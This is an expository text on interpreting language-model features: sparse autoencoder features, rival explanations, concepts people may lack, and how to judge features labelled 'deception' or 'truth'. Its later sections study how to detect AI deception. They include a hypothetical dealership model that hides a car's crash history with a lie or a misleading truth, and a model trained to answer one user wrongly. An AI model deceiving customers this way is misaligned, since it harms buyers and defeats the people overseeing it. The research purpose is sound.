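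### Finding a feature's connections

Beckmann and Queloz ask whether language models understand anything, and they distinguish three levels of organisation that might count as understanding. At the lowest level, a feature unites the many ways a thing can appear in text. At the next, the model connects features, as when the bridge feature activates others for "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937". At the highest, a circuit replaces many memorised facts with a rule. A developer can use the same levels to decide where to look. Her label for a feature concerns the first level, but most of what her theory implies concerns the other two.

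One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a small language model that other researchers trained on written records of the board game Othello. It was never given a board or the rules, yet it learned to produce legal moves. The first team to study it looked for directions that represented each square as black, white or empty and had little success. A second team looked for "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, and could read off nearly every square. Both descriptions of the board are correct, but only the second matches the model's directions. When the researchers altered the model's representation of a disc, it produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

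Two versions of Othello-GPT also show how the same theory can fit one model better than another. In the version trained on random games, the squares that most influenced a move were the ones that made it legal, as one would expect from the rules. In the version trained on championship games, distant squares that didn't affect legality mattered too. Someone who knew only the rules would understand what each square's features stood for in both models, but would be wrong about how the second used them. To predict its moves, she would also need to know something about strategy.

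Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, look for connections in the weights, without running any text through the model. They find the tokens that tend to switch a feature on by comparing the weights that set its strength with the model's representation of every input token. They find the tokens that the feature makes more likely by comparing its direction with the weights that produce the output. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B, for example, makes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice" more likely.

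Only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma models favoured a coherent group of output words like this. That proportion depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose partly by inspection, but the differences between layers changed little when they adjusted the thresholds. In Llama 3.1 8B, hardly any features in the early layers passed the test, while over half of those in the last layer did. The early features were more often tied to particular input words.

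To check that the weights predict real effects, the researchers switched off features that had passed the test, each on the text that activated it most. They compared the change in the score of the feature's top word with the effect of switching off a feature of similar size that had failed the test. Switching off the feature that had passed had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer.

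A feature can also affect attention in the next layer by changing which earlier tokens a token attends to or how strongly later tokens attend to it. For example, a feature might be active on the subject of a sentence and make later verbs attend to that subject. A linguist's theory of subjects would help explain when the feature activates, but its role in the model is to direct attention, which a list of the words it favours would not reveal. Liu and Deng's method can detect such effects in the next layer, but tracing a role that spans many layers takes more work.

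A missing link may also be somewhere else in the model. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) compare a language model to a jury that works in relays, with each day's jurors reading the notes earlier jurors left on a table. No single juror is essential, and nobody can tell from the verdict whose notes decided it. Likewise, several mechanisms in a model may do the same job, and the model may represent one concept in several overlapping ways. If a developer switches off the Texas feature and the model still answers "Austin", the feature may normally do nothing, or another mechanism may have made up for its absence. She would also have to switch off the likely substitutes to find out which.

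### Building blocks or a web

Some philosophers would say that comparing one feature with one property is a mistake. According to holism about meaning, a word gets its meaning from its relations to many other words. Grindrod argues that language models seem to work this way, because they represent words as points in a space where words with similar meanings are close together. A word's exact position matters little, and researchers treat two models as representing a word alike if the word has the same nearest neighbours in both.

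The features that sparse autoencoders find suggest an alternative to holism, in which meanings are built from parts. The meaning of "king" might be a combination of features such as masculine, royal and leader. If so, a developer could study the "royal" feature by itself and then work out what it contributes to "king", "throne" and "palace". Grindrod takes this challenge seriously but argues that holism still holds, provided the features are countable.

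She can proceed before this dispute is settled, because she has to examine a feature's connections on either view. Even if "royal" is a building block, its effects depend on the other features it connects to. Comparing neighbours, as the holist does, is a quick first check. If the features closest to "deception" concern secrets and surprise parties, her theory of lying may be of little use. But two features can be close without one implying the other. "Hot" and "cold" tend to be close together because they appear in similar sentences, though they are opposites in any theory of temperature. She therefore can't learn from a list of neighbours which features switch one another on and which switch one another off.

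### Descriptions that identify without explaining

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, a newer method that describes the model's internal state directly. One copy of a model turns an activation vector into a few short pieces of English, and a second copy turns the English back into a vector. Training rewards the pair when the second vector is close to the first. In three Claude models, the reconstructions captured roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

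Šekrst and Geld object that a successful reconstruction shows only that the English description contains enough information to identify the vector. The description could still be wrong about what the vector does. The training objective doesn't require readable English, so the developers keep the descriptions readable by starting from summaries that Claude wrote and penalising departures from that style.

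Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by intervening on the model. In one case, the description indicated that the model, which was writing a couplet, planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests show that the model's internal state affects its output. But they think it remains open whether that state is a plan or a belief, because the added vector could work much like an instruction in the prompt.

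The descriptions are still useful despite their objection. Anthropic reads them for general themes and tries to confirm those themes by other methods. In one case, the descriptions helped researchers find faulty training data that had made a model answer English speakers in Russian. A developer can best use such a description as the starting point for the comparison. If it mentions a plan to rhyme, she can work out what else a plan would involve, such as earlier words in the line that lead up to the rhyme, and then check for it.

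### Choosing between rival explanations

Two explanations can both pass such checks and still contradict each other. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two research teams that studied the same network on the same mathematical task and proposed incompatible mechanisms. To compare such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. An explanation qualifies for comparison only if it is falsifiable and describes the steps that lead from cause to effect.

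Several of the virtues have precise definitions. Accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data it was made to fit, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data that arrived later. Simplicity can be measured in more than one way, such as by the number of things the explanation mentions or the length of its shortest description. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would improve the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity. The Clock and Pizza formulas, which are rival explanations of the network with fixed attention, show how an explanation can do better than its rival on one virtue and worse on another.

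| Virtue | Clock | Pizza |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Explains about 75% of the variation in the outputs | Explains about 99% |
| Simplicity | One cosine | The same cosine and one more factor |
| Hard to vary | No: adding one factor improves the fit greatly | More so: a further factor could gain very little |
| Fruitfulness | Wrongly implies that the difference between the numbers doesn't matter | Implies errors on nearly opposite pairs, as the single-circle tests found |

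The Clock is simpler, but the Pizza's extra factor is worth the added complexity. Someone could also make the Clock fit the data by adding a list of the pairs that the network gets wrong, but every entry would make the explanation longer, and the list wouldn't help explain a network that used different circles.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value co-explanation, in which one explanation connects separate observations. Suppose an explanation implies that a network has a 50% chance of getting 1 + 7 wrong and the same chance of getting 2 + 8 wrong, but that the two errors always occur together. The chance of both errors is then 50%, whereas it would be 25% if they were independent. The Pizza connects errors in roughly this way, because both pairs have their midpoint at the centre.

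Comparing explanations by their virtues doesn't always show which one is best. The claim that all these networks share one abstract algorithm covers more networks than the Pizza does, but it is less specific about any one network's mistakes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations, but they don't offer a formula for weighing one virtue against another.

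Nanda and colleagues' explanation of the addition network was fruitful because it also helped them study how the network had learned. They had worked out the algorithm from the finished network. They then went back to each stage of training, removed the five frequencies from the output, and measured how much worse the network did on pairs it had already seen. The more the network relied on the algorithm instead of memory, the more its performance should drop. The drop began to grow after about 1,400 passes through the data, thousands of passes before the network could answer new sums. So the algorithm had been forming gradually while the test results showed no progress, although the researchers still couldn't predict when the sudden improvement would come.

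## Handling features for which people have no concept

A developer needs a theory of a feature before she can compare that theory with the model. Sometimes the passages that activate a feature most strongly fit no word she knows, and even after she tries near misses and asks experts, nobody can say what the passages have in common. People may lack a concept that they could learn, or one that they could never learn. The feature may also respond to an arbitrary mixture of things, in which case there is no coherent theory to learn.

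A list of examples often won't show whether the examples share a property that people have no concept for or have nothing in common. Suppose a doctor in 1800 had a device that lit up for lemons, raw cabbage and fresh seal meat, but not for dried peas or for lemon juice that had boiled for hours. He might well have thought the list was arbitrary. Once chemists had identified vitamin C, around 1930, they could explain what the foods shared, why boiling mattered and which other foods would prevent scurvy. The neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text also has a strange list of examples, but they probably have nothing in common.

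### Alien contents

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a community in which people have started to die younger and nobody knows why. An AI system sifts medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and picks out one factor that it finds in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, which would only need a name. But it might cut across every category people use, such as disease and violence. Cappelen and Dever call such content alien, meaning that it differs from the contents people have now, though people might still learn it from examples.

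In this story, people at least know that the system is sorting things by whether they have the factor. Cappelen and Dever give a harder example, in which a system makes maps and can redesign its own methods. It might mix spatial, temporal and political relations on one map until nobody could recognise the result as a map. They add that even a system that produces fluent English could have alien content, because it could be using English words to express contents of its own.

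One of two proposed ways to handle a feature for which people have no concept is bridging, which means finding a human idea close enough to the feature's meaning to be useful. For example, some philosophers hold that "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything. Even if they are right, a listener who treats it as the statement "I am in pain" will understand most of what matters. A developer does the same when she labels a feature "roughly, financial instability" and lists the cases where the label fails.

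The other way is integration, in which people acquire the alien content and use it themselves. They could coin a word such as "gloobish" and define it as whatever the system detects when its red light flashes. Cappelen and Dever think this is too easy, because it gives people nothing they couldn't get by quoting the system. A developer who defines "gloobish" as whatever activates feature 7,350 can, like a parrot, repeat the word without understanding it. Cappelen and Dever would prefer "gloobish" to mean the property itself, just as "elm" meant elms when Putnam used the word and deferred to experts. They aren't sure that people can defer to an AI system in this way, since deferring to someone may involve respecting what they know, and the system may not know anything. Even if people can, a developer who gained the concept this way would still have to learn how the property behaves.

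Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, replies that the unknown cause of early deaths is not alien in the sense that interests him. He compares it to Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and observed before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not observed by then. Some words like this might be too odd for people to learn in practice, but "grue" is still an ordinary predicate that applies to some things and not to others. Eklund reserves "alien" for languages with a different structure. Such a language might have sentences that don't consist of names and predicates, or it might have nothing like sentences that can be true or false.

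Eklund points out that Cappelen and Dever do not ask whether alien languages are possible. It is easy to invent one that only looks alien. A sentence made of two names, such as "Socrates Plato", seems strange, but by convention it could mean that Socrates is Plato. It is also unclear what makes a system of strange symbols represent anything. Eklund believes that alien languages are possible, but mainly because he sees no reason why they shouldn't be and rejects the arguments against them. He only speculates about whether an AI system might use one.

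Developers who use sparse autoencoders will mostly encounter the milder, grue-like kind of strangeness, because everything an autoencoder finds looks like a predicate that applies to a token to some degree. Even if a model represented something with an alien structure, the autoencoder would break it up into predicates. A feature that makes no sense by itself may therefore be a fragment of something larger, so developers should check which other features are active with it before deciding it is a concept of its own.

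### Whether people could learn every concept a model uses

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use "alien" more strictly than Cappelen and Dever do. For them, an alien concept affects what the model does and is one that people could never understand, however good the explanation. They conjecture that neural networks have few or no such concepts that matter. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism has a strong form and a weak form:

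- **Strong:** people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class".
- **Weak:** people can understand most of its important behaviour.

The principle allows people unlimited time, good explanations and tools such as external memory.

One reason to investigate the principle is that interpretability research depends on it. If most of a model's concepts were beyond human understanding, researchers could not explain the model to anyone. This dependence isn't evidence that the principle is true, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments for its truth.

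They also borrow an analogy from the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. Perhaps, in the same way, any intelligence that can explain things can understand any other that can. But simulating something is much easier than understanding it. Researchers can already compute everything a network does without understanding how it works.

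The principle's main weakness is that nobody has defined an explanatory complexity class. Until somebody does, no discovery could refute the principle, because its defenders could always assign a model that nobody can understand to a higher class. "Most" is also vague. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring it by how much of the variance in a model's behaviour people can explain, but a rare behaviour such as sabotage could matter a lot while accounting for almost none of the variance. They leave both problems to future work.

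Even if the principle is true, understanding the feature could take fifty years, which is too long for a developer who has to decide next month whether to release a model. If the principle is false, she still can't establish that a particular concept is alien, because the next person to try might learn it. She can report who tried to understand the feature and how, and treat it as one that nobody yet understands.

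### The horse that really could count

In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. Researchers now use his name for networks that succeed by relying on cues that won't hold elsewhere. One network got superhuman scores at a pinball video game without using the flippers, by nudging the table so that the ball kept passing over a high-scoring switch. On a real machine, the nudging would probably have ended the game.

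Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, worries that a network might predict well by tracking a property that is present throughout the data but for which the scientists using the network have no concept. They would then have better predictions without understanding why the predictions were right. The title contrasts such a network with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to count but was responding to his questioners' unintentional cues.

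Boge doesn't think today's networks have concepts. He thinks they have "functional concept proxies", which are internal structures that function like concepts within a task but can fail badly outside it. He thinks this makes the problem worse. A system with real concepts could probably teach them to people, whereas a system with proxies may give reasons that sound like nonsense even when it has found something valuable.

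His evidence comes largely from physics. Iten and colleagues trained a network called SciNet to predict the motion of a simulated pendulum from its past positions, and made it compress the data into three numbers. One number tracked the strength of the damping and another the spring constant, while the third hardly varied. Physicists use the same two quantities, but nobody had given them to the network. In another study, Chang and colleagues trained a network to detect a new particle in simulated data. When they reweighted the data so that the network could no longer identify the particle by its mass, it did no better than guessing in one of their two models.

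In both studies, the physicists already knew which quantity to look for. As Boge points out, Iten and colleagues could recognise the spring constant because they could plot SciNet's numbers against it. If a network found a quantity that nobody had defined, there would be nothing to plot its numbers against. The studies support his claim that networks can find useful properties without being told about them, but in neither did a network find a quantity that physicists had no concept for. Boge presents this problem as likely to arise, but doesn't claim that anyone has shown it has.

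### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. In the best-known case, an image classifier correctly identified a photograph of a panda, but after researchers added faint noise, it classified the picture as a gibbon with more confidence.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that a network fooled by invisible changes to a picture is responding to real patterns in the data rather than malfunctioning. The researchers altered each picture in a training set so that a network would assign it to a randomly chosen category, then labeled it with that category. A picture of a dog, for instance, might get invisible changes that made the network classify it as a cat, along with the label "cat". To a person,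 the new labels looked random. The researchers then trained a new network on this set, and it correctly classified about 63% of ordinary photographs in a test with ten categories, where guessing would get 10%. The invisible patterns that had made the first network classify dogs as cats must therefore also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

Such patterns predict well, but they may not be properties that anyone could have a theory of. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argued that scientists first have to find out whether the patterns are artefacts, which are by-products of the way an instrument or a network processes its input. For example, red eyes occur regularly in photographs and are a reliable sign that the photographer used a flash, but you can't learn the colour of the person's eyes from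 them. As Boge reports, Buckner divides the predictive patterns that people can't make sense of into artefacts and patterns that are really in the data but that only non-human processing can detect. Researchers can't tell the two apart by predictive success, because artefacts can be predictive too. We can interpret red eyes only because we know how a flash lights up the retina, and researchers would need similar knowledge about networks.

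Boge doubts that adversarial examples show that networks have alien concepts. If a fugitive could get past a police officer by putting on a little make-up, he says, we wouldn't conclude that the officer had alien concepts of people. But Ilyas and colleagues had pointed out that the changes that produce adversarial examples are small only by a human standard of similarity. A change that is invisible to us may remove most of the pattern that the network relies on, in which case it isn't comparable to a little make-up.

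A developer with a puzzling feature can look for signs that it tracks a single property:

1. **Does it split?** She trains a larger dictionary on the same activations. If the feature breaks up into several with plain labels that have nothing to do with one another, it was probably a mixture.
2. **Does it survive a change of instrument?** She looks for the same pattern in data from another source and in a model with a different design. An artefact of one network's processing is likely to disappear.
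3. **Do some examples predict the others?** She hides one kind of example, studies the rest and tries to predict whether the hidden kind will activate the feature. Someone who had worked out from lemons and cabbages that freshness mattered might have guessed that fresh meat would too.
4. **Do the examples share anything else?** The foods on the doctor's list all prevented scurvy, which had nothing to do with how the device picked them out.

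None of these tests is conclusive. Several models could share an artefact if they shared a design flaw, and a larger dictionary can split a genuine property into subtypes. But if a feature fails all four tests, the developer should label it as a list, such as "citations, dialogue, web requests or Korean", and not look for one theory of the whole list. She can still have a theory of each item, but learning how the model handles Korean gives her no reason to expect anything about citations.

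### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to find out whether people can learn a concept from a machine, because programs play far better than people and anyone can check the moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning something useful for a task with everything irrelevant removed. They assumed that AlphaZero represents concepts as directions in its activations, and searched for them as follows:

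1. They collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was 75 rating points ahead, enough to score about 68% against the other, so these positions probably called for something AlphaZero had learned late.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. They looked for a direction v such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ is the activation vector in the chosen line and z⁻ the one in a worse line. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.) Of the directions that qualified, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which favours directions that use few neurons.
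3. They tested whether each concept could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time. They trained it to imitate the final version on positions that exemplified the concept, then tested it on new ones. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
4. They tested for novelty by trying to reconstruct each direction from AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games, and then from the same number of positions from top-level human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which eliminated another 27.1% of those that remained.

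Fewer than twenty of every thousand candidates would pass both filters. The rest were not necessarily alien, since some were probably noise or applied to only one position, and others may already have been familiar to people.

Four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title then tried to learn the surviving concepts. They looked for the best moves in positions that exemplified a concept, studied AlphaZero's choices and took another test. All four matched AlphaZero's moves more often than before. In one of the positions, most players would continue an attack on the kingside by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to begin moving its pieces to the other side of the board.

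Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that humans can learn AlphaZero's extra knowledge. That seems right for the concepts they selected, but they chose both the concepts and the grandmasters to make success likely. They also report that the concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. The grandmasters could therefore relate what they learned to the large body of chess theory they already knew. A developer studying a strange feature in a language model may have no such theory to start from.

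It is less clear that the grandmasters grasped a theory of the new concepts. They learned from examples, and the test measured whether they chose the right move. The student network also learned from examples and got better at choosing AlphaZero's moves in new positions, but nobody would say it had learned a theory. So better play alone can't show that the grandmasters had more than a trained skill. Their comments are better evidence, because Schut and colleagues report that the grandmasters understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. But a player can admire a plan after seeing it without being able to say when it would stop working.

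On Strevens's account of grasping a property, improved recognition might be enough. Hills would also want the grandmasters to explain the concept in their own words and apply the explanation to similar cases. A researcher could test for this by asking a grandmaster which single change to the position would make AlphaZero prefer the rook capture, then running AlphaZero on the changed position. She could also ask him to teach the concept to another player in words, without showing the example positions. If that player also improved, it would be strong evidence that the grandmaster had learned something that could be stated.

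### New words for a model's concepts

The grandmasters had no name for what they had learned, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will generally need new words, both for the concepts they want to teach models and for those they want to learn from them. One of their reasons is that familiar labels can mislead. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that corresponded fairly well to whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would prefer to call its concept "sentimentₘ", with m for machine, to remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

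One objection is that existing words are enough, since a long description can always stand in for a missing word. One reply is that this may be possible but would make communication harder. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat". Another objection is that models' concepts will come to match ours as models improve. One reply is that a system that outperforms people will probably have more concepts that people lack, not fewer.

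To show how a new word might work, they added one to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google. They trained only the numbers that represent the new word and left the rest of the model alone, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. For training they used pairs of responses, one better and one worse, to prompts that contained the word. They tried this with three words:

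- **Length.** They trained a replacement for "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is at least 600 words". With the ordinary word, Gemma never met the length requirements in their test. With the new word, it met them much more often.
- **Diversity.** They asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within n tries with probability 1 − (8/9)ⁿ, which is 69% for ten tries. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 tries its average chance was only about 20%. A new word for variety made its guesses much more varied.
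- **The model's own "good".** They had Gemma score its own responses and trained a word, "goodₘ", on its highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They then asked for responses that were "extremely goodₘ" or "extremely not goodₘ", and had Gemma score 50 of each. The averages were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

The first two words carry human concepts into the model. Only "goodₘ" carries a concept from the model to humans. When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not goodₘ", Gemma refused, saying it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. This led them to find that refusals were often the responses Gemma scored lowest. Someone who had labeled the concept "good" might have expected a bad recipe and would not have thought to check how Gemma rated refusals.

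The difference in scores is modest, partly because Gemma gives most things a 4. More importantly, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether the model could use the words, not whether any person had learned a concept from them. On its own, "goodₘ" is like "gloobish", a name for whatever the model responds to. But people can put it into sentences and see what happens, as the researchers did with "not". A theory of goodₘ would have to explain each result. A developer who can't label a feature could likewise start by giving it a neutral name and recording what activates it and what happens when she steers it. She should adopt a familiar word only if its ordinary implications hold for the feature.

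### From a protein feature to a hypothesis

Biologists have begun to use features to generate hypotheses. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a model that reads proteins as strings of amino acids, much as a language model reads text. They compared the features with annotations in a protein database, such as binding sites and known motifs.

One feature matched the Nudix box, a short pattern of amino acids found in a family of enzymes. It also fired strongly on a protein whose database entry didn't list the pattern. This suggested that the protein contains a Nudix box and that the entry was incomplete. A second database, which identifies motifs by other means, supported this hypothesis. A biochemist could also test whether the protein breaks down the kinds of compound that Nudix enzymes usually do.

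The feature contributed a candidate here, but no new theory. Biochemists had worked out what the Nudix box does long before, and their theory makes the hypothesis informative because it implies what else should be true of the protein. Simon and Zou also found features that responded consistently to something in proteins but matched no annotation in the database. They had a language model write descriptions of such features from the proteins that activated them. For these features, the theory so far only describes where the pattern occurs. To build on it, biologists would have to change the amino acids where it occurs in the laboratory and find out what the protein can no longer do.

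## Judging features named after contested properties

Biologists could check the Nudix feature because they agree on what a Nudix box is. A developer checking a feature labeled "deception" must choose among several theories of deception, and which outputs the feature should respond to depends on the theory. Until she chooses one, she can't tell whether a given activation is a hit or a false alarm. The same is true of features labeled "truth", "lying" or "sycophancy".

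### Three definitions of deception

People use "deception" in at least three ways:

- **Lying:** saying something one believes to be false.
- **Intent:** trying to cause a false belief in someone.
- **Effect:** regularly causing false beliefs, whether or not anyone intends to.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind discuss versions of all three in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. This is a narrow form of the intent definition. The effect definition covers a stick insect's camouflage, which fools birds even though the insect isn't trying to fool them.

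Suppose a used-car dealer has a language model answer customers' questions, and assume for now that we know what the model believes and intends. It produces four outputs:

1. **An honest mistake.** The dealer's records wrongly say that a car has had one owner, and the model tells customers so.
2. **A role-played liar.** A customer asks the model to act out a scene with a crooked salesman. In character, the model says that a car has never been in a crash, although the scene began with the crash.
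3. **A misleading truth.** A customer asks whether a car has been in a crash. The model knows that it has. To hide this, it replies that the car passed its inspection last week, which is true.
4. **A deliberate lie.** Another customer asks the same question, and the model replies that the car has never been in a crash.

| Output | Lying | Intent | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest mistake | No | No | Yes, if customer after customer believes it |
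| Role-played liar | Depends on whether playing a part counts as saying | No | No, because the customer knows it is a scene |
| Misleading truth | No | Yes | Yes, if the model does it regularly |
| Deliberate lie | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model does it regularly |
| **A "deception" feature should activate on** | The lie, and perhaps the role-play | The lie and the misleading truth | Everything except the role-play |

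The definitions agree only about deliberate lies, so a developer who tests a feature only on those can't find out which definition it fits.

The role-play is hard to classify even under the lying definition, because an actor knowingly says false things to an audience that knows they are fiction. Smith and colleagues point out that one could argue a model knowingly playing a part always says something false, even when its character is telling the truth. One could also argue that fiction is not false at all.

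The choice of definition can greatly change how good a feature looks. In a hypothetical test, the developer collects 100 outputs of each kind, and the feature activates on 90 of the lies, 80 of the misleading truths, 10 of the role-plays and 5 of the mistakes, for a total of 185 activations.

| Definition | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lying (not counting role-play) | 90 of 185, or 49% | 90 of 100, or 90% |
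| Intent | 170 of 185, or 92% | 170 of 200, or 85% |
| Effect (if each pattern is regular) | 175 of 185, or 95% | 175 of 300, or 58% |

Under the effect definition, no feature could track the property perfectly, because a model's activations depend only on its weights and its input. If the records list one owner, the activations are the same whether the car has had one owner or three, so nothing inside the model distinguishes a mistaken report from a correct one. A developer who adopts this definition has to check the records and the customers as well as the model.

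### What the model believes and intends

Researchers can't simply assume what a real model believes and intends. Smith and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to testing a deception detector. To test one, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and those labels depend on claims about the model's beliefs and goals.

They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. Similarly, a model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably reacting to the name, not trying to make Alice believe anything. The car dealer's developer could run a similar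 test by telling the model that the customer has already read the crash report. If the model still answers the question about crashes by mentioning the inspection, it is probably not doing so to hide the crash.

People usually work out what someone believes from what she does and wants. We can guess what a hungry animal wants, so we can learn something about its beliefs from its actions. We are unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs. A chatbot also does little except make statements, so if two of them conflict, we may have no other behaviour to judge by when deciding which one it believes.

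A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and it kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning. They think it more likely that the instruction had changed the model's belief about itself, which would make these claims honest mistakes, than that the model was lying, even though Gemini normally says it is Gemini. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

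They still think researchers could identify deception in AI systems, and they expect better evidence from systems that act as well as talk. If the dealer's model told customers a car was undamaged while ordering parts to repair it, the order would be good evidence that the model believed the car was damaged.

They also consider looking for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, which amounts to adopting the definition based on lying. A detector of known falsehoods would miss the true but misleading statement about the inspection. But the developer could ask the model a yes-or-no follow-up question and run the detector on the answer, though she would still need to know what the model believes.

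### Looking for truth inside a model

If a model had a feature for which statements it represents as true, developers could compare its output with that feature. Researchers have looked for one with probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's activations. A linear probe learns a direction w and gives each activation vector x the score w·(x − m), where m is the average vector in the training examples. It classifies a statement as true if the score is above zero. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a probe needs labeled examples, so the direction researchers find depends partly on their theory of the property.

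In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark presented evidence that language models represent truth as a direction. In one of their tests, which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes, they asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true while shifting its activations from the true side of the direction to the false side. If such shifts systematically make the model's answers worse, the model is probably using the direction. But the direction seemed to differ between plain statements about cities and negated ones.

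Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that other truth probes did poorly on negated statements. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that were accurate on statements such as "Penguins can fly", but none of their statements contained the word "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't fix this. The probes had learned something that correlated with truth in the original statements but was not truth.

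Herrmann and Levinstein then proposed four criteria for deciding whether a representation in a model is like a belief. Each is a matter of degree.

1. **Accuracy.** The representation should usually be right on settled questions that the model ought to know about. This can't identify beliefs by itself, because on settled questions truth coincides with properties such as being true and easy to check online.
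2. **Coherence.** If the representation marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence should make no difference. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other. However, a representation of what most Westerners believe could be coherent too.
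3. **Uniformity.** Researchers should be able to read the representation in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
4. **Use.** The model should rely on the representation in producing its output. Suppose it recommends an umbrella for a rainy day. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use.

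(Coherence here is a property of the model's representation, whereas earlier it was a property of a person's theory.)

The criteria depend on a disputed theory of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein require beliefs to be mostly accurate, although they grant that a system trained on misleading evidence could have reasonable but false beliefs. They chose accuracy because reasonableness is much harder to test. They also acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation. Smith and colleagues hold one such view, that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps people predict what the system will do. A developer who finds no truth direction may doubt, on Herrmann and Levinstein's approach, that it is useful to say the model has beliefs, while on Smith and colleagues' view she has learned only that the model doesn't store its beliefs in one convenient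 place.

### How far truth directions generalise

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth probes generalise well, but disputes the common assumption that every language model has a truth direction. It therefore questions Levinstein and Herrmann's view that the probing techniques caused the earlier failures.

Results differ partly because researchers have looked in different layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four fairly small models. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that is always wrong scores 0.

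In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. But from layers 4 to 10 they scored close to 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", rating the false ones as true and the true ones as false. By the middle layers, they worked on both kinds of statement.

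To explain this, Poulis and colleagues compared a direction that reverses for negated sentences with one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the stable one for about 10%. At layer 12 they accounted for about a third each, and after that the stable one accounted for more. A developer who examined only layer 7 could conclude that the model had no coherent representation of truth, even though a later layer might suggest that it had one.

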